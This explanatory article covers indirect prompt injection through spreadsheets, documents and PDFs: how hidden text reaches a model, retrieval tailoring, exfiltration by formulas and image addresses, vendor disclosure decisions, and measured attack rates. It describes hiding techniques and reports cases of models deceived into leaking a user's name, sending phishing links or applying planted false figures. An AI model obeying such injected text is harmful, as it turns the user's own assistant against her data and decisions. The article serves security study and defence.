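# Indirect prompt injection through spreadsheets and documents, and how vendors classify the reports

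## What indirect prompt injection is

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text in response to text. The attacker puts text into a spreadsheet, document, email or web page. When the AI system later reads that text on someone else's behalf, the text changes the system's answers or actions. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the person using it.

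Suppose an analyst keeps a department's budget in a spreadsheet, with €400,000 set aside for outside services. She imports a table of invoices that a contractor compiled and asks the spreadsheet program's AI assistant to compare the invoices with the budget. The invoices add up to €460,000, so the department has overspent by €60,000. But a cell far down the imported table contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to leave one supplier's €80,000 out of any total. If the assistant follows that instruction, it will tell the analyst that the department has spent €380,000 and has €20,000 left, even though every amount in the table is correct.

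### The path of a request

The analyst's question is a small part of what the model receives. The software combines it with the contents of the two sheets and the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the assistant's developer wrote in advance. All the text the model receives for one response is called the *context*. It includes the white sentence, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish instructions from the material it should work on.

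Some questions need material from outside the open file. To answer them, the assistant searches a store of documents and adds the matching passages to the context, a step called *retrieval*. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The user usually doesn't choose the passages, and may not know that the file they came from exists, let alone who can edit it.

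A model by itself only produces text. *Tools* are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model's output contains a request for them, such as searching the web, opening an address, changing a cell or sending an email. NIST uses the term "agent" for an assistant that works in a loop, with each tool's result going back into the context before the next step. A page fetched at one step can therefore affect what the assistant does at the next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C advises developers to judge the possible damage by imagining that the attacker had direct access to those tools.

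Before some tools run, the user sees an *approval prompt*, a dialogue that asks her to allow the action. An approval prompt would not have helped the analyst, because the assistant only answered her and there was no action to approve. When one does appear, it protects the user only if it shows enough for her to recognise an action she didn't want.

### Direct and indirect injection

In *direct prompt injection*, the user of an AI system types text meant to make the system depart from its developer's instructions. The familiar example is a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get a model to produce output that its developer has restricted. In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party supplies the text, and the user is usually a bystander.

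NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by the access the attacker needs. A direct attacker needs "query access", the ability to send the system requests and get answers back. An indirect attacker needs "resource control", the ability to change something the system will take in while it runs. Resource control can be very easy to get, since anyone who sends invoices, applies for a job or edits a shared document has some.

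Indirect injection also harms different people. Someone who attacks an assistant directly gets the output he wanted, and the harm falls on the developer or the victims of the misuse. With indirect injection, NIST observes, the primary user is in many cases the one harmed. That user is also badly placed to notice the attack, because the instructions may be in *hidden text*, which is content that software extracts from a file but that a person viewing the file normally does not see. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, notes that injected text need not be visible to people as long as the model parses it. Even a visible sentence, in plain black type at row 3,000 of an imported table, will probably escape the user's notice.

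Some cases fall between direct and indirect injection. An attacker can alter the text that a visitor copies from a website, so that she pastes the attacker's words into a chatbot herself. This looks like direct injection because she submitted the text, but she didn't write it and doesn't want its effect. For identifying the attacker and the victim, it is more useful to ask who wrote the text than who submitted it, which makes this a case of indirect injection.

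The two forms therefore call for different security judgements. A user who persuades an assistant to write an off-colour poem gains no power over anyone else's data, and the developer can train the model to refuse more firmly or close the account. An outsider whose text steers the analyst's assistant uses her access to her files. That comes much closer to breaching a *security boundary*, a separation between users, programs or data that a vendor commits to enforcing.

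The rule has exceptions in both directions. Direct injection can be serious when the application holds data or powers that its user lacks. NIST lists attacks in which users extract private information from the context, or get an agent to run their own commands on the database behind it. Indirect injection can be fairly minor. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in his CV asking for an interview. This cheating gives the recruiter a misleading score but doesn't leak anyone's files.

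The contractor controlled the invoice table and could have typed false amounts into it, but the hidden sentence had further advantages. It left the visible amounts correct, so a person who checks the table against the paper invoices finds nothing wrong. It could also have affected how the assistant handled the analyst's own budget sheet, other files in the context and any tools it has. The hidden sentence adds least when the assistant reads one file and only answers questions about it, and it adds more with each further file or tool.

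### The name and the 2023 paper

Preamble, an AI security company, privately sent OpenAI the first known report of prompt injection on 3 May 2022, before the term existed. The report described the weakness in GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. According to Preamble's account in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble made the exchange public on 22 September.

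On 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" for a trick that Riley Goodside had demonstrated the day before. Goodside gave GPT-3 a passage to translate, and an order inside the passage made the model output a phrase of his choosing instead of the translation. Willison was concerned that programmers were building products on GPT-3 by joining a prewritten prompt to whatever the user had typed and sending the result to the model. He compared this to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs it. Willison (2025) credits the term to the Twitter user @himbodhisattva, who used it four months before he did, on 13 May 2022.

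These early attacks were direct. In the same post, Willison described a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. People sent the bot injected instructions, and one of them got it to post a threat against the president, which embarrassed the startup.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection and described it systematically in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They asked what happens if someone other than the user writes the prompt. They built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, with tools for search, web addresses, email, an address book and a simple memory. The tools returned prepared content, so no request reached a real system. The researchers also tested Microsoft's live search chatbot, Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. For that test, they used web pages on their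 own machines and put instructions in the HTML comments, which browsers do not display.

The instructions steered both the mock assistants and Bing Chat. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed one contained in a page. Its filters evidently covered what users typed but not the content it retrieved. The injection was less effective against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. It worked in small examples but lost much of its effect in larger programs.

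The paper demonstrates attacks but doesn't report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which injected text produces the attacker's intended effect. Its authors explain that measuring one across open-ended conversations was too complex for that study. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word and Excel, and they planted nothing on public pages. They say their first attempt at writing a prompt often worked. This is good evidence that the attack was possible in early 2023 and required little skill, but it can't be used to estimate how often the attack would succeed, then or now.

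### Wrong answers and leaked data

*Integrity harm* is damage from altered content, such as the analyst's wrong total, a slanted summary, or an edit that nobody requested. *Confidentiality harm* is damage from data reaching someone not entitled to it. NIST's corresponding terms are "integrity violation" and "privacy compromise". NIST also has a category for attacks on availability, which make a system slow or useless. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to time out by ordering it to do lengthy work before each answer.

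Greshake and colleagues demonstrated two kinds of integrity attack. In one, the injected text told the model to summarize incorrectly but left the choice of errors to the model. In the other, the attacker chose the falsehood, and Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In a related test, an injection made Bing Chat withhold answers drawn from *The New York Times*. When a user asked why, Bing Chat searched for material to discredit the newspaper and cited an article unrelated to the claim. Greshake and colleagues argue that such attacks add to the risk already posed by false web pages because users see the chatbot as impartial and trust its confident tone, especially when the source is long or in a language they don't know.

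To demonstrate harm to confidentiality, the researchers gave Bing Chat a hidden goal of learning the user's real name and passing it on. One of them played a journalist asking about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about his plans, his work, and whether he published under his own name. Once it had the name, it pressed him to follow a link whose address contained the name spelled backwards. Opening such a link sends the data to whoever runs the site. Sending private data to an outside party is called *exfiltration*, and it doesn't always require a click. If the assistant's window loads images automatically, private data can leave in the address of a requested image.

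An attack can combine the two kinds of harm, as this one did by corrupting the conversation to extract the name, but they look different to someone handling a complaint. A leak has a recipient, and often a logged request to an unfamiliar address. A wrong total resembles the mistakes that language models make without an attack, so a researcher who reports one needs to compare answers to the same question about the same file, with and without the injected text. Greshake and colleagues had something close to this for the Einstein case, where Bing Chat summarised the same article correctly without the injection, but they could not tell whether the injection alone had caused the error or whether the model's own earlier answers had contributed.

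### How a report reaches a decision

A researcher who finds such a weakness will normally report it to the vendor, the company that supplies the product. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports, describes the usual stages. The vendor's analysts first check that the report is accurate and rank it against their other reports, which security teams call triage. The vendor then decides whether the behaviour is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that counts as a security defect. If the vendor accepts that it is, its engineers develop and test a fix, the public learns of the flaw and its remedy, and the fix goes out to users. CERT/CC notes that stages can repeat or happen out of order.

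An accepted flaw may also receive a *CVE*, an identifier in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) deal separately with whether a vulnerability exists and with assigning the identifier. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, in guidance for one family of software, quotes the catalogue's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness in "computational logic" that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. The analyst's wrong total plainly harms integrity. It is much harder to settle whether a model that acts on a sentence in a file has a weakness in its logic or is working as language models work, and the Foundation says that assignment involves judgement.

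Payment and publicity depend on the same decision. Many vendors run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outside researchers for reports within a published scope. The software industry association BSA notes that the terms typically require researchers to wait until a fix is out before publishing. The vendor can also make a *by-design decision*, ruling that the behaviour is intended or expected and therefore not a security defect. There may then be no fix to wait for, and outsiders may learn of the case only if the researcher publishes it.

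Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft. They wrote that, from a classical security perspective, it was "a grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, since it was already common knowledge that prompts easily steer language models.

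## How text in a file reaches the model and why it can act as an instruction

The white sentence in the contractor's invoice table could steer the assistant only because software copied it from the file into the model's context. The analyst's spreadsheet program displayed the same sentence in white on a white background, so she couldn't read it, but the model received it as legible text.

### From the file to the context

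A modern Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of many smaller files written in XML, a markup language. An Excel workbook stores its cell contents in some of these files and its number formats and comments in others. The specification for this format, Office Open XML, is more than 5,000 pages long, according to *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026).

The assistant's software first *parses* the file, meaning it opens the archive and works out what each part contains. Parsing can preserve everything in the file, including a hidden row and the mark that keeps Excel from displaying it.

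Most of the loss happens during *extraction*, when a program turns the parts into plain text. Li divides extraction into three decisions: which parts to copy, whether to apply the display rules, and what order to write the text in. In Li's main example, a budget cell stores the number 1,000,000, and a common number format displays it in thousands, so Excel shows $1,000. Widely used extractors copy the stored number and ignore the format, so the model receives a budget a thousand times larger than the one on the screen. Order matters most on slides, because the specification sets no reading order for text boxes and the order therefore depends on the extractor. Extraction usually removes colour too, so white text comes out looking like any other text.

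Software can instead turn each page into an image and give it to a model that processes images. This removes most of the difference between what a person sees and what the model receives, but Li found it roughly a hundred times as expensive as extracting the text, and extraction is the usual method. Some companies do both for PDFs. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes giving the model an image of each page along with the page's text. OpenAI's developer guide *File inputs* describes the same treatment for PDFs, but only text for Word and PowerPoint files. A model that receives both could in principle notice a sentence that is in the text but missing from the image, though neither document describes a step that compares the two.

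OpenAI's interface for developers takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each spreadsheet sheet and adds information about the headers and a summary written by a model. Anything at row 3,000, whether an instruction or ordinary data, would not reach the model as a row. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, always uses code to work with spreadsheets, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. The model writes a short program to read the file and receives whatever the program prints.

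It is therefore hard to generalize about what a model receives from a file. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, found that exposure to unseen content varied between interfaces even when the provider said they used the same model. Li notes that chat assistant companies don't document how they extract content from files, so outsiders have to work it out by experiment.

Large collections of files need two more steps. OpenAI's Retrieval API, a search service for developers, has typical settings. According to its guide, the service by default splits every file into passages of 800 *tokens*, the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model processes. Each passage shares 400 tokens with the next, so most sentences end up in two passages. Splitting keeps the wording but can separate a sentence from its surroundings, or a row of figures from the headings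 that explain it.

The service then converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the user's question, and looks for the closest matches. In OpenAI's example, a question about when we went to the moon best matches a sentence about the first lunar landing, although they share no words. A search returns at most ten passages unless the developer asks for more, and nothing else in the store enters the context.

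This selection is an obstacle for attackers. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues found that ordinary questions to 11 standard collections never retrieved injected text unless someone had tailored it to the search, but they also showed that this tailoring costs little. The obstacle doesn't exist when the user opens or attaches the file herself.

Finally, the software joins the passages to the user's request. OpenAI's sample code puts the developer's instruction, to answer concisely from the sources provided, in one message. A second message, labelled as the user's, contains the retrieved passages followed by the user's question. Text that a stranger wrote arrives under the same label as the user's own words, with only a pair of tags around it. The search results can include details such as a document's author, but the sample code passes on only the file's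 name and identifier with the text. Developers can write this step differently, but if they follow the sample, the model gets no direct information about who wrote a passage or who could have edited it.

### What a person does not see

Microsoft has published a long inventory of places where an Office file can hold unseen content. Its purpose is privacy: Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks* helps people clean a file before they send it to someone else. For Excel, the inventory includes

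- hidden rows, columns and entire worksheets;
- comments, headers and footers, and document properties such as the title and subject;
- hidden names, which are labels that a workbook's author can give to cells or formulas;
- rows that a filter has removed from view;
- stored copies of the data behind pivot tables, which are Excel's summary tables.

Microsoft's Document Inspector, which searches for these items, misses some of them. In Word, it finds text formatted as hidden but cannot detect white text on a white background. In all three programs, it misses objects underneath other objects.

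Word displays white text on a white background, but the reader can't make it out. Liu and colleagues left such text out of their study because they wanted cases in which Office and the extractor disagree about a file's content. Protecting users means dealing with both hidden and camouflaged text. A program can find a hidden row by looking for one mark in the file, but to find camouflaged text it has to work out what a person could read.

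Li tested ten widely used extractors on Office files. In 19 kinds of location, at least one extractor copied content that a person can't see, and in 12 others, at least one dropped content that a person can see. Liu and colleagues worked from the specification and confirmed 21 ways to build a valid file that shows one thing in Office and yields another on extraction. They tested these on 13 extraction tools. Fourteen worked on at least two thirds of the tools that handle the format, and the other seven worked on a third or fewer. Hidden text among a file's ordinary content comes through in almost every tool, but text in more obscure places comes through only in some. Liu and colleagues kept only constructions that at least one tool exposed, so their figures don't show how often hidden content in general survives extraction.

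Some of these constructions give the model a different value from the one the user sees, without hiding anything in the usual sense. Excel stores a formula together with the result it last produced. When a user opens the file, Excel recalculates the formula and shows the new result, but an extractor that can't calculate formulas copies the stored one. In a workbook that Liu and colleagues built, the user sees the formula's new result, 57,299, while the model receives the stored result, 92,874.

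PDFs offer different ways to hide text because a PDF is essentially a list of drawing commands. Each piece of text has a position, a font, a size and a *render mode*, which tells the program how to paint the letters, or not to paint them at all. An attacker can also place text beyond the edge of the page or shrink it to a speck. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, point out that extraction discards the positions and render modes, and with them the evidence that nobody could see the text. A filter that checks the extracted text afterwards has to judge it by its content, without knowing that it was hidden.

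A font in a PDF links each character code to a shape on the page, and a separate table can link the same code to a letter for copying and searching. An attacker can make the two differ, so that a reader sees one word and the extractor copies another. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also includes invisible characters that take up no space on the screen but can still reach the model as tokens.

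Web pages, which many assistants also fetch, can hide text in equivalent ways. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts, describes text placed underneath an image and text hidden by the page's styling, but ranks matching the text to the background colour as the most common method.

Most hidden content is harmless. Accountants hide columns of intermediate results, and a scanned PDF often has an invisible layer of text that makes it searchable. Microsoft warns that deleting hidden rows may change a workbook's calculations. If a company removed everything a person can't see, it would break some files and leave its assistant unable to answer reasonable questions about others.

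### A hidden number and a hidden instruction

A buyer has quotes from two suppliers in one workbook and asks an assistant which is cheaper. Supplier A's sheet has three visible rows, for €12,000, €18,000 and €11,200, which add up to €41,200. Supplier B quotes €39,800, which is €1,400 less.

But A's sheet has a fourth row, a credit of €4,000, which A hid before sending the file. The extractor copies all four rows without marking the last one as hidden, and the assistant subtracts the credit. It reports €37,200 for A and tells the buyer that A is cheaper by €2,600.

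The assistant has done what the buyer asked, and its arithmetic is right for the figures it received, but the credit is false data. Excel's SUM function would also return €37,200 for the column, because it includes hidden rows. The row would mislead any program that read it, and might mislead a colleague who unhid it.

Now suppose the hidden row contains, instead of a credit, a sentence instructing AI assistants to recommend supplier A. Every amount in the workbook is now correct, and the SUM formula returns €41,200 because it ignores text. The assistant might report both totals accurately and still recommend A, perhaps citing the supplier's reliability, or it might get the totals wrong. In either case, someone other than the buyer has used an indirect prompt injection to change the task from finding the cheaper supplier to making the case for A. This attack works only on a system that takes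 instructions in ordinary language.

Both rows change the answer, as does every legitimate figure in the workbook. The injected text replaces part of the user's request, whereas the credit leaves the request unchanged and supplies a wrong fact. Li makes the same distinction. Li's attacks change how the model reads a document but not the model's task, and they misled all eight assistants and coding tools in the study at least once, without any instruction in the file.

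Software that searches files for suspicious commands is unlikely to flag a credit of €4,000, which contains no command. Showing the buyer the hidden row would expose either the false credit or the instruction, but checking the totals by hand is more likely to catch the credit. If she adds up A's three visible rows, she gets €41,200 and knows that something is wrong. If the row contains the instruction instead, the model's totals may match hers, and she has no simple way to check its recommendation. Li expects the most harm where one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's answer, because nobody then compares the two.

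Some text falls between the two. A hidden note might contain the false claim that the company's purchasing policy gives A preference whenever the quotes are close. The note contains no command, but an assistant that treated it as true would still recommend A, for a reason that a careful human clerk might also accept. Such a note resembles the credit more than the instruction, because it gives the assistant false information about the buyer's situation without replacing her question. But the wording alone doesn't settle it, and reasonable people could classify the same sentence differently.

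### One sequence of tokens

A database would only store the hidden sentence in the buyer's workbook, but a language model may follow it as an instruction because of how the model processes its context.

Software splits the whole context into a single sequence of tokens. In the buyer's case, the developer's instructions might fill the first 300 positions, the extracted sheets the next 2,000 and her question the last 20. The model uses all 2,320 tokens to calculate a probability for each possible next token, p(x₂₃₂₁ | x₁, …, x₂₃₂₀). The software picks a token, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The hidden sentence is in the middle of the sequence and enters the calculation the same way as the developer's instructions.

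Developers train language models on many examples in which the text contains a request and a good continuation carries it out. The behavior the models learn depends on the request's wording and position, among other clues, and no separate step checks who wrote the request. Chat systems insert markers to show where each message begins, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has learned from training how much weight to give them.

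David C contrasts this with the fix for SQL injection, the *parameterised query*. A program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database may compare that text with stored names, but it will never run it as a command. This works because a database treats commands and values as different things, whereas for a language model, he writes, there is only the "next token".

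One reason models have no separate slot for file content is that they have to interpret a file to be useful. A database can look up a name without understanding it, but an assistant that summarises a contract has to work out what the contract requires people to do. Users also quite often want an assistant to follow instructions in a file, for example when a template explains how to fill in its columns. A strict rule that file content never affects behaviour would prevent this as well as the attack.

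David C therefore prefers an older comparison, the *confused deputy*, which is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Supplier A can't open the buyer's other files, but the buyer's assistant may be able to, and A's hidden sentence reaches that assistant. Programmers can usually repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that developers should limit what it can do when confused.

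### How far the claim goes

Models have some ability to tell instructions from data, but nothing in a current model enforces the distinction. Ordinary documents often contain commands. When an email asks its recipient to reply by Friday, for example, an assistant that summarises the email normally reports the request without answering it.

Developers can strengthen a model's tendency to respect the distinction between instructions and data. David C lists training models to prioritize real instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, and methods of marking which part of the context is data. He cites Microsoft's finding that such marking makes injection harder. In his view, these methods add the distinction to a technology that doesn't inherently have it.

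Training a model to ignore injected instructions protects less than a parameterised query, which treats anything a visitor types as data. Training only makes the model likely to ignore the instructions. It might, for instance, ignore 99 per cent of those in some test. But attackers don't draw their wording at random from the test, and they can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and measured success rates vary enormously with the model and the task, so this calculation only illustrates how a low success rate can still give a determined attacker good odds.

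The claim also has limits that its supporters sometimes overlook. David C says that *current* models enforce no boundary, and he calls it very possible, rather than certain, that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection. His argument from how the technology works is a good one, but it doesn't prove that nobody could build a model with a separate channel for data. It also applies only to the model. The software around the model can still enforce rules regardless of what the text contains, for example by withholding some tools while the model handles an outsider's text.

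The argument therefore gives some support to a vendor who says that the assistant is behaving as language models do. But the vendor chose which files to feed the model, how to label them and what tools to attach, and could have chosen differently. The history of SQL injection suggests that these choices matter. David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after SQL injection was first described, because few of the websites built in the meantime were protected against it.

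### Outside data and formulas

Most of this applies to any kind of file. Spreadsheets add two difficulties, and one is that people fill them with other people's data. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* lists the usual routes: figures pasted from websites, exports from customer databases, templates from vendors, and connections that turn each incoming email into a row. Customer databases often have free-text fields, so what a customer types into a complaint form may end up in a spreadsheet that somebody opens months later. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products and so has a commercial interest in the danger, but the routes it lists are common in office work.

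A cell can also contain a formula, and some formulas contact the internet. IMAGE loads a picture from a web address. Excel's WEBSERVICE fetches data from one, as do IMPORTDATA and IMPORTXML in Google Sheets. People use these functions for company logos and exchange rates. But a formula can build the address from the contents of other cells, and the request then sends those contents to whoever runs the site.

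An injected instruction can use this to send data out of the workbook. Suppose the buyer's assistant can't browse the web or send email and can only edit cells. An instruction in A's hidden row might get it to write a formula that requests an outside address containing B's price. The spreadsheet program would then make the request, as it would for any formula. A developer who checked the assistant's list could miss this risk because none of the tools accesses the network. The formula also stays in the workbook after the conversation ends, so it may send newer figures when the program recalculates.

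Protections against older spreadsheet attacks don't help much here. Criminals have used macros, which are small programs inside a workbook, to spread malware for decades. Office can detect macros and block them in files from the internet. An injected instruction is harder to detect because it is text in a cell, just like a product description or an address.

Text documents can also carry these attacks, so PromptArmor overstates the case when it calls spreadsheets "uniquely dangerous" for AI. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), Schneier describes a demonstration that used no formula. A shared text document contained an instruction, in white size-one text, for ChatGPT to put secret keys into the address of an image. With a spreadsheet, a second program makes the request, and the edit looks routine when the assistant asks permission for it. According to PromptArmor,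 the user typically sees either an approval prompt for a cell change that doesn't show the formula, or no prompt at all.

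## Controlled experiments with hidden text in documents

An instruction hidden in a stored file causes harm only if the system retrieves the passage, any filter misses it, the model acts on it, and the user accepts the result. Most experiments test one or two of these steps and assume the others succeed, so a success rate means little without a description of the experiment's set-up.

### Whether a search finds the planted text

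Many tests of indirect injection put the attacker's text straight into the model's context. Chang and colleagues tested whether ordinary questions would retrieve it. They used 11 standard collections, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 questions and planted one malicious document per question. They counted a success when that document was among the five best matches. They tested three versions of the planted document: the injected instruction alone, the instruction preceded by the user's question, and the instruction with a short string of words that a program had chosen to match the question.

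The instruction alone never reached the top five, since an order addressed to AI assistants doesn't resemble a question about travel expenses. Adding a chosen string of 5 to 10 tokens put the planted document in the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. Two harder collections took around 15 tokens, and the success rate was typically above 80 per cent. Copying the question was less effective, and worked only about 20 per cent of the time on one of the harder collections.

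The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. The planted document only has to match the question better than the fifth-best genuine one, so a company with few files on a subject is easier to attack on that subject than a company with many.

The attacker needs to know in advance roughly what the user will ask and which *embedding model* (the program that converts text into numbers for the search) the system uses. The exact wording of the question is often unnecessary, since rewording the questions lowered the success rate by less than 10 per cent on most collections. Strings made with a small model from the Qwen family worked only 10 per cent of the time on a search that used OpenAI's embedding model, while strings made with OpenAI's model averaged 74 per cent across the models tested.

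Retrieval is a separate hurdle because the attack needs both steps to succeed:

P(attack succeeds) = P(text retrieved) × P(model acts on it, given retrieval)

If the first factor is zero, even a model that follows injected instructions does no harm. If it is close to one, the outcome depends on the second. Chang and colleagues measured the second factor using the Enron emails, a public archive of correspondence from a collapsed energy company. They had a model write ten questions from one user's mail, planted one email per question and ran each experiment five times, for 50 runs per condition. The assistant was GPT-4o, with tools for searching and sending email, looking up contacts and running code.

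The strongest version of the attack got the planted email into the top five in at least 98 per cent of cases, but its effect depended heavily on the instruction in the email. GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98 per cent of runs, gave the attacker's chosen answer in 16 per cent, and ran a script that stole login keys in 2 per cent. When several agents shared the work, the script ran 80 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs code treats a script from another agent as harmless because it never receives the original email. But they also rewrote the injected text for the multi-agent system, so adding agents may not account for the whole increase.

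GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards, so its rates are a poor guide to how current assistants behave. The retrieval results depend on the search software instead and will probably stay relevant longer, but they apply only to searches by meaning. The study didn't test systems that also match keywords or use a second program to reorder the results, and either step might move the planted document down the list.

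### What a filter loses when it gets only text

After an assistant retrieves or opens a file, a filter may check the contents before the model receives them. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested whether a detector does better when it can examine a PDF's internal structure as well as its extracted text. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and forms, and made 29,322 PDFs from them. Of these, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction, for instance placed off the page or set in white or tiny letters. The rest are harmless and include *confounders*, variants of the same documents meant to expose a detector that has only learned to recognise traces of the generating software.

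The test set had 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones, and no document had versions in both the training and test sets. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that received only the extracted text, caught about 25 per cent of the injected files. The researchers' own detector, which combined the text with details such as position, font size and render mode, caught 971 of the 973 and raised 78 false alarms.

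The evidence that extraction discards may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers trained their detector on 23,766 files from the same generator, whereas PromptGuard came ready-made. The best detector that used structure alone had an F1 score of only 0.651, against 0.960 for the combined detector. (F1 combines the share of injected files a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) A text-only detector trained on the benchmark scored 1, but it relied partly on marker words that the generator had put around every injection. The combined detector worked from text without those markers. The comparison does not include a text-only detector trained on the same cleaned text, so it does not show how much the structure adds.

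Judging by the paper's separate figures for confounders, about 8 per cent of them set off false alarms, and these made up nearly all of the total. The false alarm rate across all harmless files was 4 per cent. At that rate, an office where one PDF in 10,000 carried an injection would get about 400 false alarms for every real one. When the researchers withheld whole families of hiding methods from training, the detector still recognised several of them, but for one family it ranked the injected file above its harmless partner in only 42 per cent of pairs, which is worse than chance.

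The study measures detection and never gives the files to an assistant, so it doesn't show which extraction method leads to the most successful attacks. However, an injected file passed the study's quality checks only if the instruction appeared in the raw extracted text and did not appear when software rendered the page as an image and ran character recognition on it. An assistant that worked only from page images would therefore probably miss most of these instructions, while one that worked from extracted text would receive them.

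### Changed scores, answers and recommendations

Academic peer review is a convenient setting for measuring how hidden text affects a model's output, because a review ends in a score and a decision. It is also realistic, since authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in real manuscripts. Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite two studies of AI reviewing, one of them on hidden prompts in several languages, as evidence that text hidden in a manuscript can change the AI reviewer's scores, decision and written comments.

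Hidden text can change a paper's score without changing whether the paper is accepted. Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10, and two human reviewers and an AI system each give a paper 5. If hidden text raises the AI system's score to 7, the average rises to 5.7 and the conference still rejects the paper. A score of 8 from the AI system would raise the average to 6, which is enough for acceptance.

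The measured effect of hidden text also depends on what the AI system recommends without it. If the system already recommends accepting 95 papers out of 100, an injection written to get papers accepted can change at most five recommendations, even if it controls the model completely. A study of such attacks therefore needs to report the acceptance rate both with and without the hidden text.

Two small demonstrations used more everyday tasks. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave an algebra quiz to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked each for a complete worked answer sheet. The quiz had five problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked the same on the page but had a sixth problem hidden in its text layer. Each assistant answered each version once, in a fresh session, for a total of four answer sheets.

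With the ordinary quiz, neither assistant added anything. With the altered quiz, both solved the sixth problem correctly. Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and said it had included it for completeness. Codex also noted that the problem was missing from the visible quiz, and wrote on its answer sheet that it treated notes addressed to AI systems as content, not as instructions.

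The hidden text also contained requests aimed at the assistants, including one to state which model they were and one involving a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant complied. They evidently distinguished between a command to an AI system and an algebra problem in an algebra quiz. Howard regards the sixth answer as a failure because someone other than the user had added to the task. That is a fair description, but a conscientious human assistant who found a sixth problem in the file might also have solved it and mentioned where it came from. Four answer sheets are too few to establish how often either assistant would do this again, and Howard had no control over how the two products processed the PDF.

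ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026) describes a test much like the buyer's choice between two suppliers. The author made three Excel files with offers from invented cloud hosting companies, then asked Claude Sonnet 5, on a low reasoning setting, to pick the cheapest and return the result in a fixed data format. The model chose correctly from the clean files. The author then tampered with the most expensive offer in two ways.

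The first version of the file contained hidden instructions and an invented pricing regulation, repeated in several places. Claude warned the user about them, ignored them and again chose the cheapest company. For the second version, the author converted the offer's prices correctly from euros to dollars and added a false exchange rate of 0.68 euros to the dollar in white text. The real rate was about 0.86, so a price of $100 became €68 instead of €86. Claude applied the false rate and named the most expensive company as the cheapest. Opus 5, a larger model, made the same choice even at its highest reasoning setting, although it usually added a note about the rate.

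Like the supplier's hidden credit of €4,000, the false rate contains no command for a filter to catch. It also exploited the model's need for information it couldn't know from training. The author thinks the fixed output format made matters worse because it left Sonnet no place to mention which rate it had used. Howard's assistants wrote ordinary answer sheets, and both disclosed the hidden problem.

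ShiftMag says that the false rate fooled Sonnet consistently but doesn't give the number of trials. The second version also changed both the currency and the hidden cell. The article doesn't report a run with the dollar prices and no hidden rate, which would confirm that the rate alone changed the winner. Since the prices were converted correctly, it is hard to see what else could have changed it, and Opus's note about the rate supports this explanation. The demonstration is good evidence that the method can work on current models, but it doesn't measure how often the method works.

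### Attack rates in system cards

Developers of large models publish a *system card* with each major release, describing how they tested the model and what they found. These cards include results from far larger tests than the quiz or the price lists. Several use attacks from Gray Swan, a security firm that also runs public competitions to hijack AI agents.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test with 1,810 Gray Swan attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The attack success rate is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, averaged over the harmful behaviours the attacks target. With its safeguards on, Astra had a rate of 8.5 per cent, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 27.0 per cent. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), also come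 from a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts and show a rate of 2.0 per cent.

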